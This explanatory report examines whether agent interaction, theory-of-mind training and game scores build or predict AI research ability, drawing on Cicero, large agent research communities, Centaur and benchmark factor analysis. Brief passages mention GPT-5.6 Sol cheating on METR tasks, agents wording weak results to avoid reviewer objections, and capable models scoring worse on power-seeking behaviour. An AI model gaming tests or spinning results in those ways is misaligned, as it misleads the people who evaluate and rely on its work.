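The planner has to take account of how people really play. A program trained only against copies of itself may expect behaviour that no person would show, and people may then refuse to work with it. Cicero therefore balances the value of a move against how likely a person would be to make it. The probability it gives to move a is proportional to

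h(a) × e^(v(a)/c)

where h(a) is the probability that a person would choose the move, v(a) is its expected value and c sets how much human habits count. Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and the moves have expected values of 0.3 and 0.5. With c = 1, the better move gets a probability of only 23%. With c = 0.1, it gets 65%.

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. It scored 25.8% on average, whereas seven equal players would average about 14% each, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its language model learned from about 40,000 human games, while self-play helped train its planner. Interaction between agents therefore contributed much more to Cicero's strategy than to its conversation.

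Cicero's wins also seem to have come mostly from its planner. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports about two dozen further games, in which Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at persuasion and deception. Another Meta program, Diplodocus, had already beaten strong human players by planning alone in a version of Diplomacy without any talking, though a silent player might do badly in a league where everyone else was making deals. Researchers could measure what the dialogue added by entering two copies of Cicero in the same league and letting only one send messages.

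### Werewolf and poker

A modern language model can plan and negotiate without a separate part for each. Interaction with other agents might also improve its reasoning, but the gains SPIRAL reported from self-play were much smaller when another group repeated the training. Most contests between language models measure their abilities but don't train them.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, added two social games to their Game Arena in 2026. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others have to identify them through discussion. In poker, players bet without seeing their opponents' cards. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both games and in chess.

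Since the same two models also led at chess, their success at Werewolf may have come from general reasoning rather than social skill. The rankings also compare models only with each other, so a model could do well at Werewolf by spotting habits that other language models share and still be easy for a person to fool.

### What research agents gain from each other

Playing hide-and-seek changed the agents' networks, whereas research agents' networks usually stay the same when they exchange messages. Any benefit to research agents then has to come from sharing the work, passing on findings or catching each other's mistakes. Such cooperation could speed up AI research even if no individual agent became more capable.

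Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, gave agents a server where they could post and read research reports. The agents looked for better ways of prompting a language model to solve mathematics problems. Those that could read earlier reports improved the model's score more than those that could not, and several groups sharing reports improved it further. But several groups also do more work than one, so some of that further gain would probably have occurred without sharing.

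Other results are less encouraging. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which teams of agents did worse than their best member. This can happen when a team gives a wrong suggestion as much weight as a right one. Adding agents may not bring much variety either. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human papers in the same research areas and found the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. Agents built on different language models often explored the same parts of an area.

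### A community of 936 agents

In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published a much larger test, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories did research for 12 weeks. People provided the computers, budgets and topics but were supposed to leave the coding and writing to the agents (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Each agent typically took a single study from the literature review to publication. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. Their research was mostly about small language models, so the test bears directly on AI research ability.

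Times Higher Education reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers. Maier gives the human figure as 90% and says the comparison covers only continual learning, which is research on teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. In the same comparison, 11% of agent papers and 76% of human papers proposed a solution that beat the best existing one.

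These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The 166 human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour novelty, while the 125 agent studies had passed no such selection. In a separate comparison with 202 human preprints, the agents scored only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a 10-point scale. However, those scores came from two language models that read only the text and may therefore judge novelty poorly.

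The same judges rated the agents' work about two points higher for experimental rigour. Interaction doesn't seem to explain this, because the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Agents in the other 34 laboratories could also talk and review each other's work, but their papers were not significantly different from the human ones.

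Reviewing helped most when the reviewer ran the code. Reviewers in the agents' journal who only read the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor later turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion. Another agent checked its own study after seeing an editor's warning and found that the answers had leaked into its test. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% without the leak, and the agent withdrew the paper.

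The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. One of the isolated agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made a similar mistake. It tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data from the inner workings of TabPFN, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. A reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Interacting with hundreds of other agents did not eliminate the problem, probably in part because about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models and had the same blind spots.

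Some kinds of contact between agents made their research worse. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leading approach instead of trying others. The agents also built very little on each other's work, judging by their citation chains, which were no longer than chance would produce.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Large groups of agents look much better in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that the speed of a fluid can become infinite under a smooth outside force. They found it 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

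The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. That is about one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents sent all the messages, they averaged 270 each, compared with about 10 each in the 12-week study.

But OpenAI changed several other things during the run. It had assigned some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and switched to a better version of the model partway through. Any of these could have been decisive, and even the original model was far more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

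People also made the decisions that agents find hardest. They chose the problems, recognised that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes promising, and decided where to concentrate the computing power. The agents' task had a definite goal, and a computer could check whether they had reached it. The 936 agents could run code to check their numbers, but not to check their interpretation of them.

### Coordination or more computation?

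With enough agents, one of them may succeed without any help from the rest. If each has a probability p of solving a problem on its own, and their attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% for 100 agents and 63% for 10,000. Real attempts are less independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a large group's success does not by itself show that communication helped.

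Researchers could test whether interaction builds general ability by giving several groups of agents the same model, tools and total number of tokens, and varying only how much contact the agents have with each other.

| Set-up | What an improvement on the row above would show |
|---|---|
| One agent works alone | – |
| Many agents work separately | Independent attempts are better than one long attempt |
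| Many agents receive occasional summaries of each other's findings | Sharing findings helps |
| Many agents also exchange messages | Discussion or dividing up the work helps |

Researchers would need to repeat each set-up on many problems and use the same version of the model throughout. They should also compare each team with its best member working alone, since a team can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one.

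Doing this on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run, in which 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, would be impractical. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens the agents wrote, including those for other problems, would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million. The Euler run is a more realistic model for an experiment. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, so each run would cost around $37,000 if cost is proportional to agent-hours.

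Interaction between agents matters for an intelligence explosion even if it never makes an individual agent more capable. In Eth and Davidson's growth model, progress accelerates if λ, the gain from having more researchers work at once, is greater than β, the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Better coordination would raise λ by reducing duplicated work. If β were 0.7, for example, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase r, the ratio of λ to β, from 0.86 to 1.14, and progress would accelerate instead of slowing. Agents that crowd around an early leader duplicate a lot of work, so there may be plenty of room to improve coordination.

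## Do models of human behaviour add to general ability?

Agents that share a project duplicate less work if each can tell what the others know and what they will do next. People make such judgements constantly, and AI researchers have tried to reproduce them by training systems to infer people's beliefs or predict their behaviour. These systems might help with research directly, or the training might improve their reasoning about other things.

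### Sally, Anne and a network that watches

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, because she doesn't know Anne moved the marble.

Harder versions require working out what one person thinks another believes. If Sally secretly watched Anne through the window, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket. This is a second-order question, and some tests for AI go up to the fourth order.

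In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a network that uses the movements of simple artificial agents on a grid to predict what they will do next. One part summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third combines the two summaries into a prediction. ToMnet had to learn from examples how agents behave, whereas earlier programs usually assumed that agents plan more or less rationally.

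In the first experiment, each agent chose among five actions at random, but with its own fixed preferences. If an agent has moved left once, the best estimate of the chance that it will choose left next time is

(α + 1) / (5α + 1)

where α is low if most agents in the population strongly favour one action and high if most spread their choices evenly. At α = 0.01 the estimate is 96%. At α = 3 it is 25%, barely above the 20% that one would assume before seeing the agent do anything. Nobody gave ToMnet this formula, but after training on 1,000 agents its predictions came close to it.

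In later experiments, the agents could see only part of the grid, and ToMnet learned that the agents sometimes acted on false beliefs. ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally–Anne test. But it was trained only on small grids, so it could not answer a written question about Sally, just as AlphaZero could not play poker.

### Do language models infer beliefs or recognise the story?

Language models can answer written false-belief questions, although nobody designed them to, as the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2023. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, cite replies by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues, who suggested that the models might be using shortcuts. For example, a model that has read many versions of the Sally–Anne story may have learned that the answer is the container where Sally first put the marble. That answer is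 wrong if the containers are made of glass, because Sally can see where the marble is now.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts in eight popular tests and found them in four. The worst was Hi-ToM, which asks questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. Simply answering with the object's location when the first person named in the question left the room gets 95% of the questions right. This rule ignores everyone else's beliefs, yet its accuracy on third- and fourth-order questions is 99%. Shortcuts worked less well on questions about intentions than on questions about where someone thinks an object is.

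A high score on a test like Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence of inference, but it doesn't show that the model used the shortcut. Newer tests are more informative because they vary the task. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a false-belief experiment based on one psychologists had run with people. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that someone else will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave the right container a probability of almost 100% every time, while the older GPT-4o was erratic.

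Models did worse when they had to use a belief than when they had to report it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), they had to plan and act to make someone else believe something. The differences it reports between models imply success rates on the false-belief tasks of about 80% for GPT-5, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *OmniToM* (2026), models classified characters' beliefs, for instance by content or source, and GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90 out of 100 on false-belief stories. All of these models date from 2025, and models from late 2026 are much more capable in general, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

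In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap, in which a model may correctly work out what a character believes but ignore this when it predicts what the character will do. They narrowed the gap by training small models to write if-then rules that connect what a person sees to how the person acts. Rules written by the larger of these models also helped GPT-4o-mini, which had not had this training.

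### What training on these tests teaches

Two groups used reinforcement learning to train the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on theory-of-mind questions and reached opposite conclusions. Sarangi and Salam's model improved from 27% to 91.5% on one test after training on questions from it. On OpenToM, which they did not use in training, the untrained model scored 59.2% and the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. A version trained on Hi-ToM did better on fourth-order questions (94%) than on first-order ones (73%). This would be surprising if the model was reasoning about beliefs, because each order adds another belief to track.

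Zhong and colleagues attribute the conflict to the training data. Sarangi and Salam trained on three tests, all of which failed the audit for shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues trained on one of those three, they also saw scores on a different test fall, from 43.6% to about 35%. Training on OpenToM, which passed the audit, raised the score on a different clean test from 67.5% to 70.4%. The model also improved from 46% to 74% on second-order questions after practising only first-order ones.

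Models trained on clean data therefore seem to learn something more general than a shortcut, though they gained only three points on a different test. Neither group tested whether the training improved anything besides theory of mind.

### Centaur

A system can also predict people's actions without being asked about their beliefs. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this with data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and which key the person pressed, then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the key presses. The training took five days on one chip and adjusted only added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of those in the original model. The work later appeared in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict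 and capture human cognition* (2025).

Binz and colleagues measured accuracy by the average negative log-likelihood, L, of people's actual responses, so a lower L is better. The table gives their results as e^(−L), the probability that the model typically gave to what the person did.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
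| The story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure (three options in place of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in almost every experiment. Its advantage on new tasks is more impressive than its advantage with new people, because the psychologists' models are each designed for one kind of experiment and often work badly on others.

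Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur had learned statistical patterns in the transcripts. They took the four tasks on which it did best and removed information it should have needed. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four. It did so again when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. When they removed everything except the person's earlier key presses, it still beat those models on two tasks.

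The last result is the most damaging. Some people tend to repeat their previous choice and others to alternate, and a model can exploit this without knowing what the task is. The order to answer J is a less convincing test, because Centaur was meant to predict a person who, as the transcript showed, was not obeying it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using the task description to some extent.

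An analysis by Binz and colleagues supports the critics on one point. In two experiments, they had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the person's other choices, and it only matched the psychologists' models. Its lead in those experiments therefore came from having access to the other choices.

Other critics object that accurate prediction doesn't explain how people think. Science (2025) reports complaints that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and has superhuman reaction times. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces the mixture of strategies people use in a planning task without any explicit mechanism for planning. This objection matters a great deal for psychology but less for AI development, where a model that reliably predicted people would be useful however it did so. Reliance on shortcuts matters for both fields, because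 a pattern learned from old transcripts may not hold in a new situation.

### Simulating a particular person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tried to simulate 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then read the transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

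The 2024 result became widely known as "85% accurate". *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a normalised figure:

normalised accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves two weeks later

People change their answers, so a simulation can't fairly be expected to match all of them. But dividing by a number below 1 also makes weak predictions look better. A later version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

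| Basis of the prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

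Giving everyone the same answer earns a normalised score of 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The last column is a fairer measure because it shows how much of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency each method closes. By this measure, an interview is very informative and basic facts about a person are nearly useless.

The success didn't extend to behaviour. In economic games played for real money, simulations given interviews and survey answers were no more accurate than those given basic facts, and both made choices that were too rational. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a new collection of experiments on more than 200,000 people. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well it predicted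 that participant's responses. These details provide much less information than a two-hour interview, so the finding doesn't contradict the survey results, but it suggests that a model given a description of someone won't necessarily behave like that person.

Predicting survey answers may not take much understanding of people either. Park and colleagues also used decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, without the interviews. The trees learned from other participants' answers to the target questions, which Claude did not see, and scored 72.6%, almost the same as Claude's best result. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a system small enough to run on a laptop predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude was more accurate on new questions, where it misplaced about 3.3%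 of answers and the small system misplaced 4.7%. Specialised training can substitute for general ability on familiar questions, but general ability helps more on new ones.

### Which way does the influence run?

GPT-5's results on false beliefs are good evidence that general training can produce social reasoning, but such training doesn't always make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues' 2026 study compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants or reasoners. Post-training made them slightly worse at predicting human responses, and in the Qwen family the loss grew with each generation. People make systematic mistakes, and a model trained to give correct answers tends to stop predicting those mistakes. GPT-5's freedom from the curse of knowledge may be an example. It helps the model work out what Sally believes but makes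 it harder to predict what a person would say about her.

The effect of social modelling on general ability matters more for an intelligence explosion than the reverse effect. If learning about people made a model better at everything else, social modelling would be a route to general intelligence. The few experiments that test this have shown small effects or none.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on standard AI benchmarks before and after training it on 10 million human choices. Its overall performance stayed the same, and it improved clearly on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common human misconceptions. The training may have added so little because it changed few parameters, or because it rewarded the model for predicting people's mistakes as much as their good decisions.

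*MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result from murder-mystery games. Each agent plays a character with a secret history, and the characters question each other before voting on who the murderer is. Training made the model more likely to repeat whatever the winning side did. Afterwards, a model with 7 billion parameters typically scored 2.5 to 3.3 points higher in mathematics and in following instructions, with smaller gains on tests of knowledge. More complicated mysteries produced larger gains.

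A better understanding of the other characters probably doesn't explain the model's improvement. When Cai and colleagues gave the trained model only to the innocent characters, those characters caught the murderer in 25.6% of the simpler games, compared with 40.7% for untrained ones. In the complicated games, the rate fell from 58.1% to 42.7%. The trained characters asked more questions, and another language model rated their conversation more highly, but they were worse at the one task that depended on working out who was lying. Practice at following a long, detailed script could explain the improvement in following instructions, and perhaps some of the improvement in mathematics.

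*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) trained a model in a different social skill, learning from a teacher. The model attempted mathematics problems over several turns while a teacher who knew the solution commented on its attempts. After this training, it also made better use of a teacher's comments on coding problems, where the teacher could see the test results. Its first attempts at these problems were about as good as the untrained model's, so the training improved its use of feedback without making it a better programmer.

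Models of people have contributed to general AI mainly as tools for training other models. The reward used to train InstructGPT came from a model of human behaviour, a network that predicted which answers people would prefer. It predicted only one kind of judgement and did not model false beliefs, yet it helped turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Better predictions of what experts would approve of might similarly help make research agents useful.

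### Where research depends on other people

Some research tasks require a model of another mind and many do not.

| Research task | What the agent has to work out about others |
|---|---|
| Carrying out an unclear request | What the person wants and takes for granted |
| Writing up a result | What readers already know and will doubt |
| Dividing work within a team | What each member knows and is about to do |
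| Designing a test for a model that may cheat | What that model will try |
| Finding a bug | Occasionally, what the programmer intended |
| Making a small model train faster | Nothing |
| Watching a training run for faults | Nothing |

Theory of mind is most valuable when an agent works for days without supervision and nobody is available to answer its questions. For example, if a researcher tells an agent to make an evaluation faster, the agent could use fewer questions, but this would ruin the work if the researcher planned to compare the scores with last month's. The agent can't learn of that plan from the code. An agent with a good model of the researcher would guess it, and an agent without one could ask. Asking is slower but often safer, and an agent that has learned to use feedback gets more from the answer.

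Reviewers are a harder case, because convincing them is not the same as being right. An agent that can predict objections can run the missing experiment before anyone asks for it, but it can also word a weak result so that nobody objects. Better theory of mind would not have helped the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study much, because AI reviewers had already told them the objections. They lacked the judgement to see which objections called for new experiments.

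Teams of agents sometimes fail because one misjudges what another knows. *ToMAS* (2026) turns recorded failures of this kind into test questions and training rewards, but only when the other agent's state of knowledge can be identified. It notes that other failures need changes to how the team is organised. Software agents can also avoid much of the need to guess what others know if each one records what it is doing in a shared file, whereas people forget to write things down and sometimes have reasons not to.

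Designing tests for other AI systems may be the exception that grows in importance. A test designer has to anticipate attempts to cheat, like those GPT-5.6 Sol made on METR's tasks. This requires a model of how AI systems behave, and knowledge of human behaviour could mislead the designer. ToMnet is closer than Centaur to what a test designer needs, since it learned about unfamiliar artificial agents by watching them. Rabinowitz and colleagues hoped such a system would help people understand AI.

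Much of the work that could accelerate AI progress, such as finding more efficient training methods, needs no model of other people. For most tasks that do need one, today's AI models can probably already infer enough, or could ask a question or check a shared record instead. But Burnell and colleagues, who count social cognition among their ten faculties, acknowledge large gaps in the available tests of it, so a weakness that matters for research could have gone unnoticed.

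## Do scores on games and social tests predict AI research ability?

Even if playing games doesn't make a model better at research, its game scores might still predict its research ability. That would be useful because a direct test can take days and cost thousands of dollars per model, while a game can take minutes and a program can score it.

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so game scores and research ability would rise together even if the two had no specific connection, just as older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Researchers therefore have to work out how much of any correlation is due to general capability.

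### Finding a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers can look for one in language models as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that no test dominates because its scores happen to vary more.
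3. Find the weights for the tests that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible.
4. Use each model's weighted total as its general score, and calculate how much of the variation in the whole table this one number captures.

This is called principal component analysis. A related method, factor analysis, is meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each.

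If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the general score captures a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, analysed 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which had an average correlation of 0.675 across chat models. If every pair of tests had exactly that correlation, a general factor would account for 70% of the variance in scores, very close to the 70.8% they found. A large general factor therefore mostly restates that scores rise together, without explaining why.

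Early studies disagreed about whether there was one factor or several. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation: comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict text. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which suggests that improving one ability can harm another. But the sample was small, and the reasoning factor may largely describe what set two closely related models apart from the rest, since two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored above 3 on it and no other model scored above 1.04.

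Later work mostly favours a single factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a factor that explained 65.6% of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explained 75% across 10 tests of 156 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to a lack of variety in the tests and models. A factor can only reflect the abilities tested, and none of these studies tested whether a model chooses good research questions.

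### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Tables of published scores are full of gaps, because nobody runs every model on every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. They borrowed a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI uses a version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which assumes that

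expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty (145.4). On WeirdML, in which a model writes programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems, α is 0.08, and increasing a model's capability from 140 to 150 raises its expected score from 39% to 59%. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, α is 0.21, and the same increase raises the expected score from 25% to 72%.

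The index now covers 264 models and 59 tests. The tests, listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, include chess puzzles and BALROG, a collection of games. They also include METR's time horizons and PostTrainBench, which are closer to AI research. On PostTrainBench, agents try to improve a language model by training it further.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale, while a typical single test explained 62%. METR's tasks include some in machine-learning research engineering, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The result is therefore good evidence that general scores predict performance on tasks similar to part of AI research, but much weaker evidence that they predict research judgement, which most of METR's tasks don't require. Epoch AI now uses the time horizons to calculate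 the ECI, so repeating the comparison with the current index would be partly circular.

### What remains after removing general capability

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related among models with the same general capability. Let a be the correlation between game and research scores, b the correlation between game scores and the general factor, and c the correlation between research scores and the general factor. Then

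partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Suppose a = 0.80, b = 0.90 and c = 0.85. These figures are invented, because none of the studies here measured all three for a game and a direct test of AI research. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is 0.035 less than a. Dividing this difference by √(0.19 × 0.2775), or about 0.23, gives a partial correlation of about 0.15.

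The game score is still a useful guide if it is the only score available, since it explains 64% of the variation in research scores (0.80²). But the general factor alone explains 72%, and adding the game score would raise this only to 73%, so the game score tells us little more about a model's research ability once its general score is known.

The partial correlation of 0.15 is very sensitive to small errors. If the correlation between game and research scores were 0.85 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.37. If it were 0.75, the partial correlation would be slightly negative. Even if 0.15 were exactly right, researchers would need about 340 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. The ECI covers fewer models than that, and many of them are closely related.

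The general score should also come from tests other than the game and the research test. If it includes the game, controlling for it also removes part of what the game measures beyond general capability. If it measures general capability poorly, controlling for it leaves some general capability in the game and research scores, which makes the partial correlation look too large.

### Applying the "Safetywashing" method

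Ren and colleagues wanted to identify safety tests that merely track general capability. A developer could use such a test to present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. For each safety test, they calculated the correlation between models' scores on the test and their general capability scores. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815.

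ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral norms, had a correlation of 0.82 with general capability, so it is little different from another capability test. MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, had a correlation of −0.50, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Scores on game-based tests therefore don't always rise with general capability, and much depends on whether researchers score success or conduct. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which tests would track capability, and they recommend measuring the correlation for each test.

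A high correlation with general capability is a problem for safety research, but it can be useful for predicting research ability. Scores on a game that closely tracks general capability are an easy way to predict any skill that also tracks it, though they add little information beyond other tests that do the same.

Several recent studies compare game scores with scores on other tests, though mostly one test at a time rather than with a general score. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for each other, and their rankings broadly matched those on tests written by experts. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had models play computer-generated card games with betting. It predicted each model's strength on ten new games before any matches in those games took place, and the predictions were very accurate. This shows that results on some games can predict results on similar games, which is a much smaller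 step than predicting research ability.

*SocialGym* (2026) measured play in social games, including some in which players have secret roles. Results in these hidden-role games correlated with both general reasoning and theory of mind, more closely than results in economic games did. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), however, a test of eight two-player games correlated at most moderately with each of nine established tests.

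| Test | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *GENSTRAT* | New games of the same kind | 0.96 |
| *GENSTRAT* | Card games without betting | 0.83 |
| *The Token Games* | ARC-AGI puzzles | 0.84 |
| *The Token Games* | SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 0.72 |
| *SocialGym*, hidden-role games | General reasoning and theory-of-mind tests | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* | Nine established tests | 0.66 at most |

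Most of these figures are about as high as the correlations between ordinary capability tests. The lower ones are harder to interpret. A game may correlate weakly with other tests because it measures an ability they miss, or because luck strongly affects its results. Researchers could tell these apart by running the game twice and checking whether the models rank in the same order.

The evidence is better that some social tests measure something distinct from general knowledge and reasoning. In two of *SocialGym*'s hidden-role games, measures of how models played correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, a theory-of-mind test, but at only 0.34 to 0.51 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. If the difference is real, such games measure theory of mind well but are a poor substitute for a test of research ability,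 since most research doesn't depend on working out what someone else believes.

### From toy games to photographs

Scores on a test can also correlate with performance outside games without the test improving that performance. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that can interpret images on 1,000 problems from simple games and 400 based on real photographs and videos. Both sets covered fine-grained perception, spatial reasoning, constraint reasoning (satisfying several rules at once) and planning. For example, a model might count the blocks in a drawing of a stack, or work out which assembly step comes next in a furniture video. The models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.935.

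Much of this correlation comes from the large gap between strong and weak models. Among the six models that scored above 40% overall, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.5, though six models are too few for a reliable estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 15 points on the games but was about two points behind on the real images. Toy games therefore seem much less helpful for choosing among the best models for research than for separating strong models from weak ones.

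If the games measured four separate abilities, the game score for each ability should predict that ability in the real world better than the other game scores do. The published scores only partly fit this. Real-world constraint reasoning had a correlation of 0.91 with constraint reasoning in games and 0.87 with planning in games. But planning in games predicted real-world perception slightly better than perception in games did (0.85 against 0.79). One would expect this pattern if the games mostly measured a model's general capability.

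Liu, Feng and colleagues also tested whether seeing solved games could improve models' real-world performance, which game scores predicted well. They showed four models a solved game problem before each real-world one. This raised scores for constraint reasoning by 4.9 points on average but lowered them for perception by the same amount, and overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. One example in a prompt is much less than training, so training on the games might have had a larger effect.

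*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found that models that were good at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, also tended to be good at mathematics and coding. But *lmgame-Bench* found that training a model on Sokoban did not improve its school mathematics.

### Why do scores rise together?

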